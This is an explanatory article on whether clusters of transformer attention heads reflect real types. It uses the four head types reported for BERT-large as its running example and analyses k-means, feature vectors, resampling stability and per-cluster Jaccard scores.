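# Are clusters of attention heads real? Stability across cluster counts, algorithms and two-dimensional plots

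## Attention heads, clustering and the four types reported in BERT

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or other data as a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or patches of a picture. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that determine how much each token draws on the others. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and any specialisation among them arises in training rather than being assigned. Researchers who want to understand a model therefore often sort its heads into types. A common method is to describe each head with a list of measurements, then apply a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items without needing labelled examples.

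A clustering algorithm returns groups for almost any data, and most of the popular ones require the user to choose how many. An algorithm set to produce four groups will produce four, whether the heads fall into four kinds or seven, or are spread evenly with no distinct kinds. A published list of head types may describe the model, or it may mostly reflect the algorithm and its settings.

The running example here is *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and colleagues, 2020), a short paper on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The paper used k-means to sort the 384 heads of the larger version of BERT into four types. Researchers still cluster heads. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) ran k-means on 149 heads of a protein language model. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński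 and colleagues, 2026) clustered the 72 heads of an image model to find redundant ones before pruning.

### What an attention head computes

An attention head starts from the vectors that currently represent the tokens. From each token's vector it computes a query and a key, two shorter vectors of length $d_k$. The score of token $i$ for token $j$ is the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides every score by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and passes each row of scores through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

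$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of all tokens, one per row. If a token's scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The result is a square table $A$ with one row and one column for each token. Entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The head uses each row as weights to average the value vectors, then passes the averages on to the rest of the network. So $A$ records where a head takes information from, but not what that information is or what later layers do with it, and a clustering that uses only $A$ has the same limit.

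A heatmap of the table often shows an easily recognisable pattern. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a review, lists several. In early layers of language models, the weight often gathers near the diagonal because tokens attend to their neighbours. Some heads attend to one fixed relative position, such as the token just before. Others follow grammar, with a verb attending to its subject or a pronoun to the noun it stands for. In others, most tokens attend to the same place, often the first position or a special token. BERT has one special token at the start of every input, which some tasks use for classification, and another that separates the parts of the input.

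Guan and colleagues describe the patterns they saw in such heatmaps as diagonal, vertical or dense. A diagonal pattern is a stripe along the diagonal, so attention stays local. A vertical pattern is a stripe down one column, which means many tokens attend to the same token. A dense pattern has no dominant stripe, and the weight spreads fairly evenly across the table.

### From a head to a feature vector

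A single head produces a table of 90,000 weights for a text of 300 tokens, and the size of the table changes with the length of the text. A clustering algorithm such as k-means needs every head in the same format, so the researcher reduces each head to a feature vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Each vector can be treated as a point, and two heads are similar when their points are close together.

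There is no standard feature vector for a head, and recent papers use quite different ones. Pomerants and colleagues use nine measurements, including how consistently a head attends at a fixed offset, how strongly it favours particular amino acids, how much its attention changes when the input changes, and how large its output is relative to that of its layer. Three of the nine depend wholly or partly on the head's output, which cannot be determined from the attention table alone. Książek and colleagues record the largest weight that the classification token gives to any patch in each of 50,000 images, and compare heads by correlating these values. Two heads are therefore similar if their largest weights rise and fall on the same images, even if one head's are always lower. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also uses correlation, but on whole attention profiles, for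 the 20 top-ranked heads in each of 17 models.

These choices are made before any clustering and limit what it can find. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015), a statistician's essay on the philosophy of clustering, illustrates this with social class. A sociologist can define classes by ownership, occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, and the choice of variables determines which kinds of class can be found in the data. Similarly, a vector of attention distances can distinguish heads that attend to nearby tokens from heads that attend to distant ones, but not a head that attends to verbs from one that attends to pronouns if both attend about five tokens back.

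Using a single vector per head also assumes that each head has one characteristic behaviour. However, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads whose heatmaps combine strong weights around the diagonal with vertical lines, and suggests that some heads may have several behaviours. An average over many texts would place such a head somewhere between the patterns it combines.

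### How k-means works

Once the heads are points, k-means divides them into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. In the survey *Data clustering*, Jain (2009) writes that several people invented the method independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and that it has remained popular because it is simple and fast and has worked well in practice.

The algorithm tries to place k centres so that the points lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. For points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it seeks to minimise

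$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j=1,\dots,k}\ \lVert x_i - c_j\rVert^2$$

which is the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre. Starting from some initial set of centres, k-means alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each point to its closest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the average squared distance, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change. The output is a partition, which assigns every point to exactly one group. The group numbers are arbitrary, so two runs that differ only in swapping "group 1" and "group 2" produce the same partition.

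For example, suppose the algorithm has to split nine points on a line, at 1 through 9, into two clusters, and the centres start at 1 and 2. The point at 1 goes to the first centre and the other eight go to the second, so the centres move to 1 and 5.5. The points at 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre and join it. The centres move to 2 and 6.5, so the point at 4 also joins the first cluster. The centres then move to 2.5 and 7, and nothing changes after that. The final clusters are the points from 1 to 4 and the points from 5 to 9.

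If the centres start at 8 and 9 instead, the same steps end with 1 to 5 in one group and 6 to 9 in the other. Both answers have a total squared distance of 15, so neither is better. The point at 5 changes groups only because the starting centres changed. The nine points are evenly spaced, so they have no real division into two groups.

The example is artificial, but it shows several general properties of k-means. The algorithm stops at a local optimum, as von Luxburg notes in *Clustering stability* (2010), a review of the theory. No further assignment or shift of centres improves the result, although a quite different arrangement might. Finding the best arrangement is computationally hard even for k = 2, according to Jain, and the usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting positions and keep the result with the smallest error.

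Researchers also cannot choose k by minimizing the error, because adding clusters never increases the lowest possible error. For the nine points, the lowest total squared distance is 60 with one cluster, 15 with two and 6 with three, and it reaches zero when every point has its own centre. Researchers therefore need another criterion. Jain describes the typical practice as running k-means for several values of k and selecting the partition that looks most meaningful to an expert in the field.

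The border between two neighbouring clusters lies halfway between their centres, whether that is an empty region or the most crowded part of the data. With ordinary straight-line distance, the method favours compact, roughly ball-shaped groups, and it may split a long, thin cluster because that lowers the squared distances.

The argument of Guan and colleagues also involves Gaussian mixtures and t-SNE. A Gaussian mixture models the data as draws from k bell-shaped distributions and gives each point a probability of belonging to each one. t-SNE plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours together.

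### Three meanings of "there are four types of head"

There is no general definition of a correct clustering. In a note titled *Clustering* (2018), Shai Ben-David calls the task ill-defined because a clustering, unlike a classifier's predictions, can't be checked against known answers. In *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012), von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon conclude that one cannot judge a clustering without knowing its intended use. For attention heads, "there are four types" could mean at least three things, and some are much stronger claims than others.

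The weakest claim is that four groups make a convenient partition. A researcher with 384 heads to describe may want four averages in place of 384 separate vectors. Hennig calls such aims "constructive", because the researcher splits up the data for practical reasons, whether or not any essential difference separates the groups. k-means suits this aim because it looks for the partition that gives the least squared error when each head is represented by its group's average, and for this aim that partition is the right answer by definition. The partition can be judged by how much detail the four averages lose and whether someone else who repeats the procedure gets roughly the same groups. A partition into five might be just as convenient, but that would be no objection to using four.

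A stronger claim is that the heads crowd together in four parts of the feature space, with few heads in between. This fits one established definition of a cluster, which Jain gives as a region of high density separated from others by regions of low density. Ben-David treats finding such separations as a different problem from grouping similar points. The nine points on the line illustrate the difference, because k-means grouped nearby points together and placed a border where there was no gap. Supporting the stronger claim requires examining the space between the groups and checking whether data without any clusters would produce a result that looks the same.

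Evidence of separate dense regions is hard to get for attention heads. Jain warns that methods which search for dense regions struggle in high dimensions, because the points are so spread out that dense regions are hard to tell from sparse ones. A few hundred heads are a small sample for some twenty dimensions. Hennig also cites a 1988 result by Donoho that, for any distribution with a given number of density peaks, there are others with many more peaks that no amount of data could distinguish from it. Data can therefore give good reason to claim at least four dense regions, but a claim of exactly four always depends on a further assumption about how smooth the distribution is.

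The strongest claim is that heads of one type do a job in the model that heads of another type do not. This is usually what makes a list of head types interesting, but the feature vectors alone cannot show it, since they were used to define the groups. It needs evidence from outside the clustering, such as how the model's behaviour changes when someone disables one type of head, or whether the types differ on a measurement that was not used to form them. Hennig includes such a match with outside variables among the properties that a researcher may want clusters to have.

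Heads with distinct functions could overlap completely in a space of attention distances. Hennig gives a similar example from an attitude survey, where men and women are a meaningful division of the respondents but their answers may not differ noticeably, let alone form two separate clouds. Two well-separated clouds of heads can also contribute to the output in the same way and differ only in some detail that the features happen to measure.

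A paper can move from one claim to another within the same sentence. Guan and colleagues describe a method to classify heads, which needs only the convenient partition. They also report "strong clustering behavior" and show a plot with separate groups, which suggests gaps. They then prune the types one at a time to assign them roles in the model, which is a claim about function.

### What Guan and colleagues measured

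Earlier researchers had named the common attention patterns by looking at heatmaps, and in one case had labelled heatmaps by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. Guan and colleagues wanted a procedure that needed no human labels. They ran BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, on 1,000 randomly chosen samples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages of text. For the main clustering, they used a version of the model that had already been fine-tuned on SQuAD.

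Each head became a vector of 21 numbers. Sixteen of these are distance windows. For a text of $L$ tokens, the authors divide the possible distances between tokens into $N = 16$ bands of width $L/16$ and add up the attention that falls into each band, averaged over all tokens $s$. If $B_i$ stands for the distances in band $i$, leaving out zero, the feature for that band is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s}\sum_{d\in B_i}\left(A_{s,s-d} + A_{s,s+d}\right)$$

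The two terms cover the tokens before and after $s$, and a term that points beyond the end of the text counts as zero. Each window is 20 tokens wide in a text of 320 tokens and 10 wide in a text of 160, so the features measure distance relative to the length of the text, not in tokens. A seventeenth feature measures the attention of tokens to themselves. The last four measure attention to the start marker, the separator, the comma and the full stop. The authors then average each feature over the 1,000 samples.

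The windows exclude attention to the four special tokens, and the 21 numbers sum to one. (This is exactly true only if each distance belongs to a single window, but neighbouring windows overlap at the edges in the paper's printed formula.) A head's vector therefore shows how it divides its attention among 21 destinations. Only 20 of the numbers can vary freely, and more attention to one destination means less to the others. This constraint produces some of the correlation among the features, and would do so in any set of heads.

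The budget also affects which differences count as large in k-means. Pomerants and colleagues rescale every feature to the same variance before clustering, while Guan and colleagues mention no such step. Suppose a head moves 0.3 of its attention out of ten distance windows, 0.03 from each. The squared distance between the old and new vectors is 0.099 if the whole 0.3 goes to the separator, but only 0.024, about a quarter as much, if it spreads evenly over the six remaining windows. Without rescaling, attention that concentrates on one special token therefore counts for more than the same amount moving from far windows to near ones.

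The features are also not neutral because the authors designed them around patterns that earlier work had described. They included the special tokens because vertical stripes tend to fall there, and the windows because these distinguish diagonal from dense patterns. This is a sensible way to build a measurement, but it makes groups resembling "vertical", "diagonal" and "dense" more or less expected. Their resemblance to the earlier descriptions is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the features had come from elsewhere.

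### How they arrived at four

To check whether the heads form clusters, the authors first plot all 384 with t-SNE and write that the plot "clearly demonstrates four clusters". They take the number of clusters from this plot, run k-means with k = 4, and use the resulting labels to colour the points in the same plot. Finally, they examine the heatmaps and average features in each group and name the groups.

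| Type | Where the attention goes | Main location | Reported share | Heads implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Mostly distant windows, little to special tokens | First layers | 26.04% | 100 |
| Diagonal | Mostly near windows, a medium amount to special tokens | Almost all layers | 25.56% | 102 |
| Dense-and-vertical | Distant windows and special tokens | Middle layers | 34.11% | 131 |
| Vertical | Special tokens, far more than in the other types | Higher layers | 13.28% | 51 |

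The reported shares add up to 98.99%, although k-means assigns every head to a cluster. One of them, 25.56%, is probably a misprint for 26.56%. The other three shares correspond to 100 (26.04%), 131 (34.11%) and 51 (13.28%) of the 384 heads, which leaves 102 heads, or 26.56%. No whole number of heads gives 25.56%, since 98 heads would be 25.52% and 99 would be 25.78%. The 25.56% figure appears in both the preprint and the copy of the paper on Guan and colleagues' university website.

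Dense-and-vertical heads, the largest of the four groups at about a third of the total, combine the long-range attention of the dense type with the special-token attention of the vertical type. Together these three types hold 282 heads, and much of the difference between them is in how much attention goes to special tokens: little in dense heads, a good deal in dense-and-vertical heads, and most of it in vertical heads. This description fits either three separate kinds of head or a continuous range from dense to vertical that k-means has cut in two places. The diagonal type, whose heads also show a few vertical stripes, looks more distinctive, but the paper's box plots only summarise each feature within each type, so they cannot show how many heads sit near the borders.

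The authors give four supports for their choice of k = 4. They report no comparison with artificial data that lack clusters.

- The t-SNE plot appears to contain four groups. The authors name this as their reason for using four clusters in the rest of the paper.
- The clustering is stable under resampling. When they refit k-means on random halves of the data, about 94 to 96% of the heads keep their group, depending on the version of BERT.
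- A Gaussian mixture gives "similar results". The paper attaches no number to the comparison.
- People can interpret the four groups. The authors also obtained stable clusterings with k = 3 and k = 5, and set them aside because they could not tell the resulting patterns apart by eye.

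## Stability when the data are resampled

Of the four pieces of evidence for k = 4, only the stability result is quantified. Guan and colleagues ran ten fits of k-means and report that 94 to 96% of heads kept their group. They cite von Luxburg's review for the method, which is based on the idea that groups reflecting something real about the heads should reappear in slightly different data. How strongly 96% supports the grouping depends on what they resampled and on the percentage that data without any clusters would give.

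### Measuring instability

Let $S_n$ and $S'_n$ be two samples of $n$ points from the same source, and let $C_k(S)$ be the clustering that an algorithm produces from a sample $S$ when the user asks for $k$ groups. Von Luxburg defines the instability of the algorithm as the expected distance between the two clusterings:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(k,n) = E\big[\,d\big(C_k(S_n),\,C_k(S'_n)\big)\big]$$

The expectation $E$ is an average over all pairs of samples one might draw, and $d$ is some measure of disagreement between clusterings. An instability of zero means the algorithm returns the same groups every time.

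The measure of disagreement has to ignore the numbering of the groups, since the numbers are arbitrary. The minimal matching distance does this. For two clusterings $C$ and $C'$ of the same $n$ points, it is

$$d_{\mathrm{MM}}(C,C') = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{C(x_i)\neq \pi(C'(x_i))\}$$

Here $\pi$ is a renumbering of the groups, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two clusterings put $x_i$ in different groups and 0 if they put it in the same one. The formula gives the share of points that still differ after the second clustering's groups are renumbered to match the first as closely as possible. With four groups, there are 24 numberings to try.

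In the previous section's example of nine points on a line, two runs of k-means produced partitions that differed only in where they placed the point at 5, so the minimal matching distance between them is 1/9. If the second run had numbered its groups in the opposite order, the labels would have differed on eight of the nine points, but the distance would still be 1/9.

When the groups are numbered to maximize agreement, two partitions into k groups always match on at least 1/k of the points, however unrelated they are, so the minimum for four groups is 25%. The adjusted Rand index, another common score, corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

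### The procedure step by step

The definition assumes an unlimited supply of fresh samples. A researcher with one data set has to imitate them, usually as follows:

1. Draw several subsamples at random, for example halves of the data.
2. Cluster each subsample with the same algorithm and the same k.
3. Extend each clustering to all the points. With k-means, this means assigning every point, including those left out of the subsample, to the nearest centre.
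4. For each pair of clusterings, match the group labels and compute the distance.
5. Average the distances over all pairs.

A researcher who wants to choose k repeats this for a range of values and picks the k with the lowest average.

The amount of change to the data in step 1 matters. Von Luxburg warns that a very small subsample can destroy the structure the researcher is looking for, while a very small change to the data makes the algorithm return the same answer each time, which she calls trivial stability. She adds that the right amount of change is hard to determine in practice.

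Step 3 is needed because two subsamples contain different points. Two random halves of 384 heads have about 96 heads in common. Bootstrap samples are as big as the original data set but drawn with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. They overlap more than random halves do, by about 40% according to *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (2016). That paper describes both comparing only the shared points and predicting a group for every point. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (2020) recommends a prediction rule that suits the algorithm. The nearest-centre rule suits k-means because k-means assigns points the same way.

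*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a package that automates most of these steps. The package repeatedly draws two subsamples, clusters both, and computes the adjusted Rand index on the points they share. It also trains a classifier on the groups from one subsample and checks whether its predictions match a separate clustering of the points left out. Wycik, Tang and colleagues added this second score because they consider stability necessary but not sufficient. They write that simple partitions are often "disproportionately stable" without offering any scientific insight.

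The raw instability also tends to rise with k, whatever the data. Von Luxburg shows this for points spread uniformly over a square. Some researchers therefore divide the raw instability by that of artificial data without clusters, or by the value they get after shuffling the group labels. Von Luxburg says that in her experience dividing often makes no difference, though she had not studied it thoroughly.

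### Why a wrong k can be stable

Much of the theory concerns an idealised k-means that always finds the best possible centres. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pal (2006) proved that the instability of this version goes to zero as the sample grows for every k at which the k-means objective has a single best solution, even if that k is a poor choice. Instability stays above zero only if several solutions tie for best.

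Two large samples from the same source will give almost the same partition if a single set of centres is best for that source. Each sample closely resembles the source, so its best centres will lie close to the source's. The partitions will be similar whether or not k matches the number of real groups.

Von Luxburg illustrates this with three round clusters, two of which lie close together. With k = 2, the best solution merges the two neighbours and keeps the third separate. Every large sample gives this answer, so the result is stable even though k is wrong. If the three clusters instead form an equilateral triangle, merging any two is equally good. Random variation in the sample then determines which pair is merged, so two samples give different answers two times in three.

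For large samples, stability depends on symmetry, and real data are rarely perfectly symmetric. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is poorly suited to choosing the number of clusters. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) found something similar when it clustered numerical representations of short texts, repeating the clustering 100 times with 80% of the texts, with 80% of the dimensions, or with new random seeds. Agreement hardly changed once there were more than ten clusters, and stability gave no strong reason to reject any value of k.

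### How points near the borders affect stability

Real samples are finite, and at a finite size some partitions are more stable than others. Von Luxburg summarises work by Shamir and Tishby, who multiplied the instability by $\sqrt{n}$ to cancel its decline with sample size. If the objective has a single best solution, the rescaled instability approaches a fixed value:

$$\mathrm{RInstab}(k)=\sum_{i<j}\ \int_{B_{ij}} \frac{V_{ij}}{\lVert c_i^{*}-c_j^{*}\rVert}\; p(x)\,dx$$

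Here $B_{ij}$ is the border between clusters $i$ and $j$, $c_i^{*}$ and $c_j^{*}$ are their best centres, $p(x)$ is the density of points at $x$, and $V_{ij}$ describes how much the border fluctuates from sample to sample. The distance between the centres is in the denominator because a small movement of the centres can shift or tilt the border much more when they are close together than when they are far apart.

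The formula adds up the density of points along the borders. Each new sample moves the borders slightly, so only points near a border change groups. A border through a crowded region causes more changes than one through a gap. If the border runs through empty space, the rescaled instability is zero.

This gives a reason to read high instability as a sign that k-means has split a dense region. Low instability is a less reliable sign of gaps between clusters. Von Luxburg mentions counter-examples in which the centres fluctuate parallel to the border, so the border stays in place even though it runs through a dense region. She considers these examples artificial and expects low instability to indicate gaps in most real data, but she presents this as a conjecture.

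If the conjecture is right and the data consist of well-separated, compact groups, idealised k-means tends to be unstable when k is too large, because some border has to cut through a real group. When k is too small, the result tends to be stable, because the algorithm merges whole groups and its borders still run through the gaps. Under these assumptions, stability at k = 4 is evidence that BERT's heads form at least four groups, but it gives much less evidence about whether they form five or six. This inference depends mainly on the assumption that separate groups exist, which is in dispute for attention heads.

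### Random starts

In practice, k-means can stop at a local optimum, and which one it reaches depends on the starting centres. Von Luxburg distinguishes two sources of instability. Cluster borders "jitter" when different samples shift a single solution slightly, and the algorithm "jumps" when different starting centres lead it to quite different solutions. She expects jumping to matter more, because two different solutions usually disagree on many more points than two slightly shifted versions of the same one.

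Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, explain why jumping can be a sign that k is too large. If the data have well-separated clusters and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. One centre per cluster then leads to only one outcome, but with three centres and two clusters, the random start determines which cluster gets two centres and is split. They proved this for two well-separated bell-shaped distributions on a line and conjecture that it holds more generally.

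The argument does not cover the case where k is too small. Some clusters then have no starting centre, and the centres move between clusters in ways that are hard to predict. Von Luxburg gives an example with three bell-shaped clusters and k = 2. K-means nearly always merges the same two clusters when all three are equally large, but the pair it merges varies when one cluster holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each. So the idealised rule that too few clusters give stable results does not always hold for k-means in practice.

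Random starts also affect how a stability test should be run. Bubeck and colleagues simulated data sets of 100 points from known clusters and compared three tests, which varied only the starting centres, only the sample, or both. On an easy data set with four equal clusters, all three identified the right number. On data with four clusters of unequal size, and on data with ten clusters in ten dimensions, instability had a clear minimum near the right number in the two tests that varied the starting centres, but not in the test that varied only the sample. Keeping the best of 50 k-means runs made little difference, although Bubeck and colleagues had expected it to hide some of the instability.

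K-means can give a different answer from some random starts even when most starts agree. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) ran k-means with k = 4 on 1,625 feature vectors from the model Qwen3, using starting centres chosen by the authors. It then repeated the fit from 50 random starts, matched the labels, and assigned 251 vectors from another model, R1-Distill, to the resulting clusters. Most of those vectors fell in the same cluster as before in 42 of the 50 fits, but their main cluster was different in the other eight. The authors treat the result as robust, which is reasonable for a claim about most fits, but a single random start would have had about a one in six chance of giving a different main cluster.

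Von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about using stability to choose k for k-means. She limits this to data with a small number of compact clusters, on the order of ten rather than a hundred, and notes that no one can say how large a sample has to be for the large-sample results to apply.

### A line with no clusters

The theory mostly describes data that has clusters, but to judge the result on BERT, it is more useful to know how stable k-means is when there are none. The following calculation takes the simplest such case, in which 384 points, the number of heads in BERT-large, are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1. It uses a large-sample approximation and assumes that k-means always finds the best solution.

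With k = 2, the best border for all 384 points is at 0.5. A fit to a random half uses 192 points and puts the border halfway between the mean of the points on the left and the mean of the points on the right. Suppose that accidents of sampling move these two means by $e_1$ and $e_2$. If the border moves by $\delta$, each mean also follows it by $\delta/2$, because the points between the old and new border switch sides. Therefore

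$$\delta = \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{e_1+e_2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = e_1+e_2$$

Each mean comes from about 96 points spread over a length of 0.5. If the points were independent draws, its standard deviation would be $0.5/\sqrt{12\times 96}\approx 0.0147$. Because they are half of a fixed set, drawn without replacement, this is multiplied by $\sqrt{1/2}$, giving 0.0104. The border's error is the sum of two such errors, so its standard deviation is 0.0147.

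Two independent fits then place their borders about 1.13 standard deviations, or 0.017, apart on average. Because the points are evenly spread, about 1.7% of them lie between the two borders, and the fits agree on the other 98.3%. Across ten fits, the lowest and highest borders are 3.08 standard deviations, or 0.045, apart on average, so all ten fits agree on 95.5% of the points.

With k = 4 there are three borders, and moving one of them also affects its neighbours. If $\delta_i$ is the shift of border $i$, the same reasoning gives

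$$2\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}-\delta_{i+1} = 2(e_i+e_{i+1})$$

where $\delta_0$ and $\delta_4$ are zero because the ends of the line are fixed. Each of the four means now has a standard deviation of 0.0074, and solving the three equations gives the values in the table.

| k | Standard deviation of each border | Average agreement of two fits | Points on which all ten fits agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0147 | 98.3% | 95.5% |
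| 4 | 0.0244, 0.0329, 0.0244 | 90.8% | 74.8% |

These points have no gaps or crowded regions, yet two fits with k = 2 put more than 98% of them in the same clusters. When k = 4, the middle border moves most because it has a movable border on each side.

Having more points near the border lowers the agreement, as the theory predicts, but only a little. If the 384 points follow a bell curve instead of an even spread, the best border for k = 2 runs through the densest part. The same calculation then gives an average agreement of 96.2% between two fits, and all ten fits agree on 89.6% of the points.

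k-means can give the same answer on every run even when the data contain no clusters. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) generated 2,000 points with six variables from a single bell-shaped cloud and ran k-means on the same points from different random starts. When the variables were correlated, the usual criteria favoured k = 2, and the adjusted Rand index between runs was 1.00. Correlation stretches the cloud, which gives it an obvious place to cut, and every run halved it there. When the variables were uncorrelated, the best-scoring k was 7 and the index averaged only 0.34, because a round cloud can be divided equally well in many ways. Since k also differed between the two cases, the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation.

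BERT's features are correlated too, in part because each head's 21 numbers must sum to one. If the heads vary mainly along one or two directions, a clustering algorithm could also divide them in the same places each time the data are resampled.

### What the figures for BERT could mean

Guan and colleagues report one stability figure for each of four versions of BERT-large: 95.98% for the pre-trained model, 96.26% after fine-tuning on SQuAD, 95.98% after fine-tuning on MRPC (a test of whether two sentences mean the same) and 94.37% after fine-tuning on MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another). They summarise this as "over 95%" of heads, but the MNLI figure is lower. BERT-large has 384 heads, so roughly 14 to 22 heads change groups, depending on the version.

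It is unclear how the authors counted agreement. They define stability as the proportion of samples on which all the fitted models agree. For 384 heads, this should be a whole number divided by 384, but none of the four reported figures fits. For example, 369 heads would be 96.09% and 370 would be 96.35%, but the reported figure is 96.26%. Nor can 96.26% be an average of ten such proportions. The figures are probably averages over more comparisons, such as the 45 possible pairs of ten fits. All four figures are compatible with that, but so is any other percentage to two decimals. The authors may also have counted something other than heads, such as each head's vector for each text.

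Agreement among all ten fits is a much stricter test than the average agreement between two fits. On the evenly spread line with k = 4, agreement is 75% among all ten fits and averages 91% between two.

It is also unclear what they halved. They write that they "randomly split 50% training data", fitted the models to it, and made predictions for the whole data set, which could be the 384 heads or the 1,000 texts. The word "samples" does not settle this, because they use it for the texts when describing the features, but then conclude that the heads "are clustered stably with a limited amount of data".

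In the standard test, which splits the heads in half, each fit used 192 heads and assigned the other 192 to the nearest centre. The result is moderately encouraging. Agreement of 94 to 96% is higher than the 91% that two fits reach on the evenly spread line, and much higher than the 75% for all ten. At k = 4, the heads are easier to divide consistently than an even spread along a line, which rules out one simple picture of heads without types. Other such pictures remain possible because the heads lie in 20 dimensions, where a single elongated or uneven cloud could give higher agreement than the line does. The paper reports no value for such a cloud, and the comparison needs one made to resemble the actual heads.

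Even then, the result would apply only to these heads, because the 384 measured are all the heads in BERT-large and not a sample from a larger population. Halving them shows that the partition does not depend on a few unusual heads, but it cannot show that a second BERT, trained from a different random start, would have the same four groups.

If they halved the texts instead, each fit used all 384 heads, with features averaged over 500 texts rather than 1,000. If a feature of some head has a standard deviation of 0.1 from text to text, its average over a random half will typically differ from the full average by only about 0.003. K-means then receives almost the same 384 points every time, which comes close to the trivial stability that von Luxburg warns about. High agreement would usefully show that 500 texts are enough to measure a head's average attention, but we would see it whether the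 heads had four types, seven types or none.

On this reading, it is also surprising that the agreement is not higher. With such small shifts, only heads very close to a border should change groups. If 4% of all heads still do, either quite a few sit almost exactly on a border, or k-means sometimes reaches a different solution. Neither would support the claim that the heads fall into four separate groups. The paper does not report how many random starts each fit used, so we cannot tell these explanations apart.

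Repeating the test would settle most of this, and clustering 384 vectors takes a computer only seconds. The write-up would need to state what was halved and give the average agreement between pairs of fits, the agreement across all ten, and the same figures for comparable data without clusters. The paper also reports stable clusterings with three and five groups, and without figures for those, the figures for four are little evidence of whether four is the right number.

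### Stability of individual clusters

A single figure for the whole partition can hide large differences between groups. In a 2007 paper on measuring stability cluster by cluster, Hennig points out that some clusters in a partition may be very stable while others are extremely unstable. His method uses the Jaccard coefficient, which measures the overlap of two sets $A$ and $B$ as the number of points in both divided by the number of points in either:

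$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The researcher clusters the full data, then draws bootstrap samples and clusters each one. For each original cluster, the researcher finds the most similar cluster in each new clustering and computes the Jaccard coefficient between the two, using only points in the bootstrap sample. The average of these coefficients is the original cluster's stability score, which lies between 0 and 1.

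R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's program, recommends 100 bootstrap samples and offers rough guidelines for the average score:

| Average Jaccard coefficient | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | What a valid, stable cluster should reach |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Possibly a real pattern, but its exact members are very doubtful |
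| Below 0.6 | Not to be trusted |

In any single run, a cluster with a coefficient of 0.5 or less counts as "dissolved". The manual also warns that an inflexible clustering method can produce clusters that are stable but not valid. K-means does this when it cuts a long cloud of points in half.

The scores can vary a lot within one partition. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) applied the method to a k-means partition of 8,808 urban areas into 17 groups, with 100 bootstrap samples and a slightly lower threshold of 0.70. Eleven of the 17 passed. The authors matched whole partitions to each other instead of looking for the most similar cluster each time, and found that the matching sometimes failed for the smallest groups. For one group they preferred the median score to the mean, because a few failed matches can pull the mean down.

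The smallest group in BERT is the vertical type, with about 51 heads, and a high overall figure could hide a low score for it. Suppose 15 heads change groups in a typical fit, so overall agreement is 96%. If all 15 move from the vertical type to the dense-and-vertical type, the vertical type keeps 36 of its 51 heads and its Jaccard coefficient is 36/51, or 0.71, which is below the guideline for a stable cluster. The dense-and-vertical type grows from 131 to 146 heads and scores 131/146, or 0.90, while the diagonal and dense types score 1. If each type instead lost a quarter of the 15 heads and gained as many, the vertical type would score 0.86 and the other three above 0.9.

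Knowing which heads change groups, as well as how many, could help to distinguish two explanations of BERT's groups. If dense, dense-and-vertical and vertical heads form a continuous range, the heads that change groups should lie along the two borders within that range, and the diagonal heads should mostly stay where they are. If there are four separate types, the few heads that move should be isolated cases with no pattern. Wycik and colleagues compute a stability score for each point, based on how often each pair of points lands in the same group over many resamples, and such scores could show which heads move. Guan and colleagues give only the overall percentages, which fit either explanation.

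## Stability when the number of clusters changes

Another stability test is to cluster the same data with different values of k, rather than resample the data at a fixed k, and track which cluster each head is assigned to. Guan and colleagues clustered BERT's heads with k = 3, 4 and 5, so they had the results needed for this test, but they do not report how the three partitions relate to one another.

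When k rises from four to five, k-means may split one group and leave the others alone, so that each new group lies wholly inside an old one. The two partitions are then nested. They describe the same arrangement at two levels of detail, and the extra group is a subtype. Alternatively, the heads may reshuffle, with the fifth group taking heads from several old groups while the borders between the rest also shift. A head's type then depends on the researcher's choice of k, which makes it hard to call that type a property of the head.

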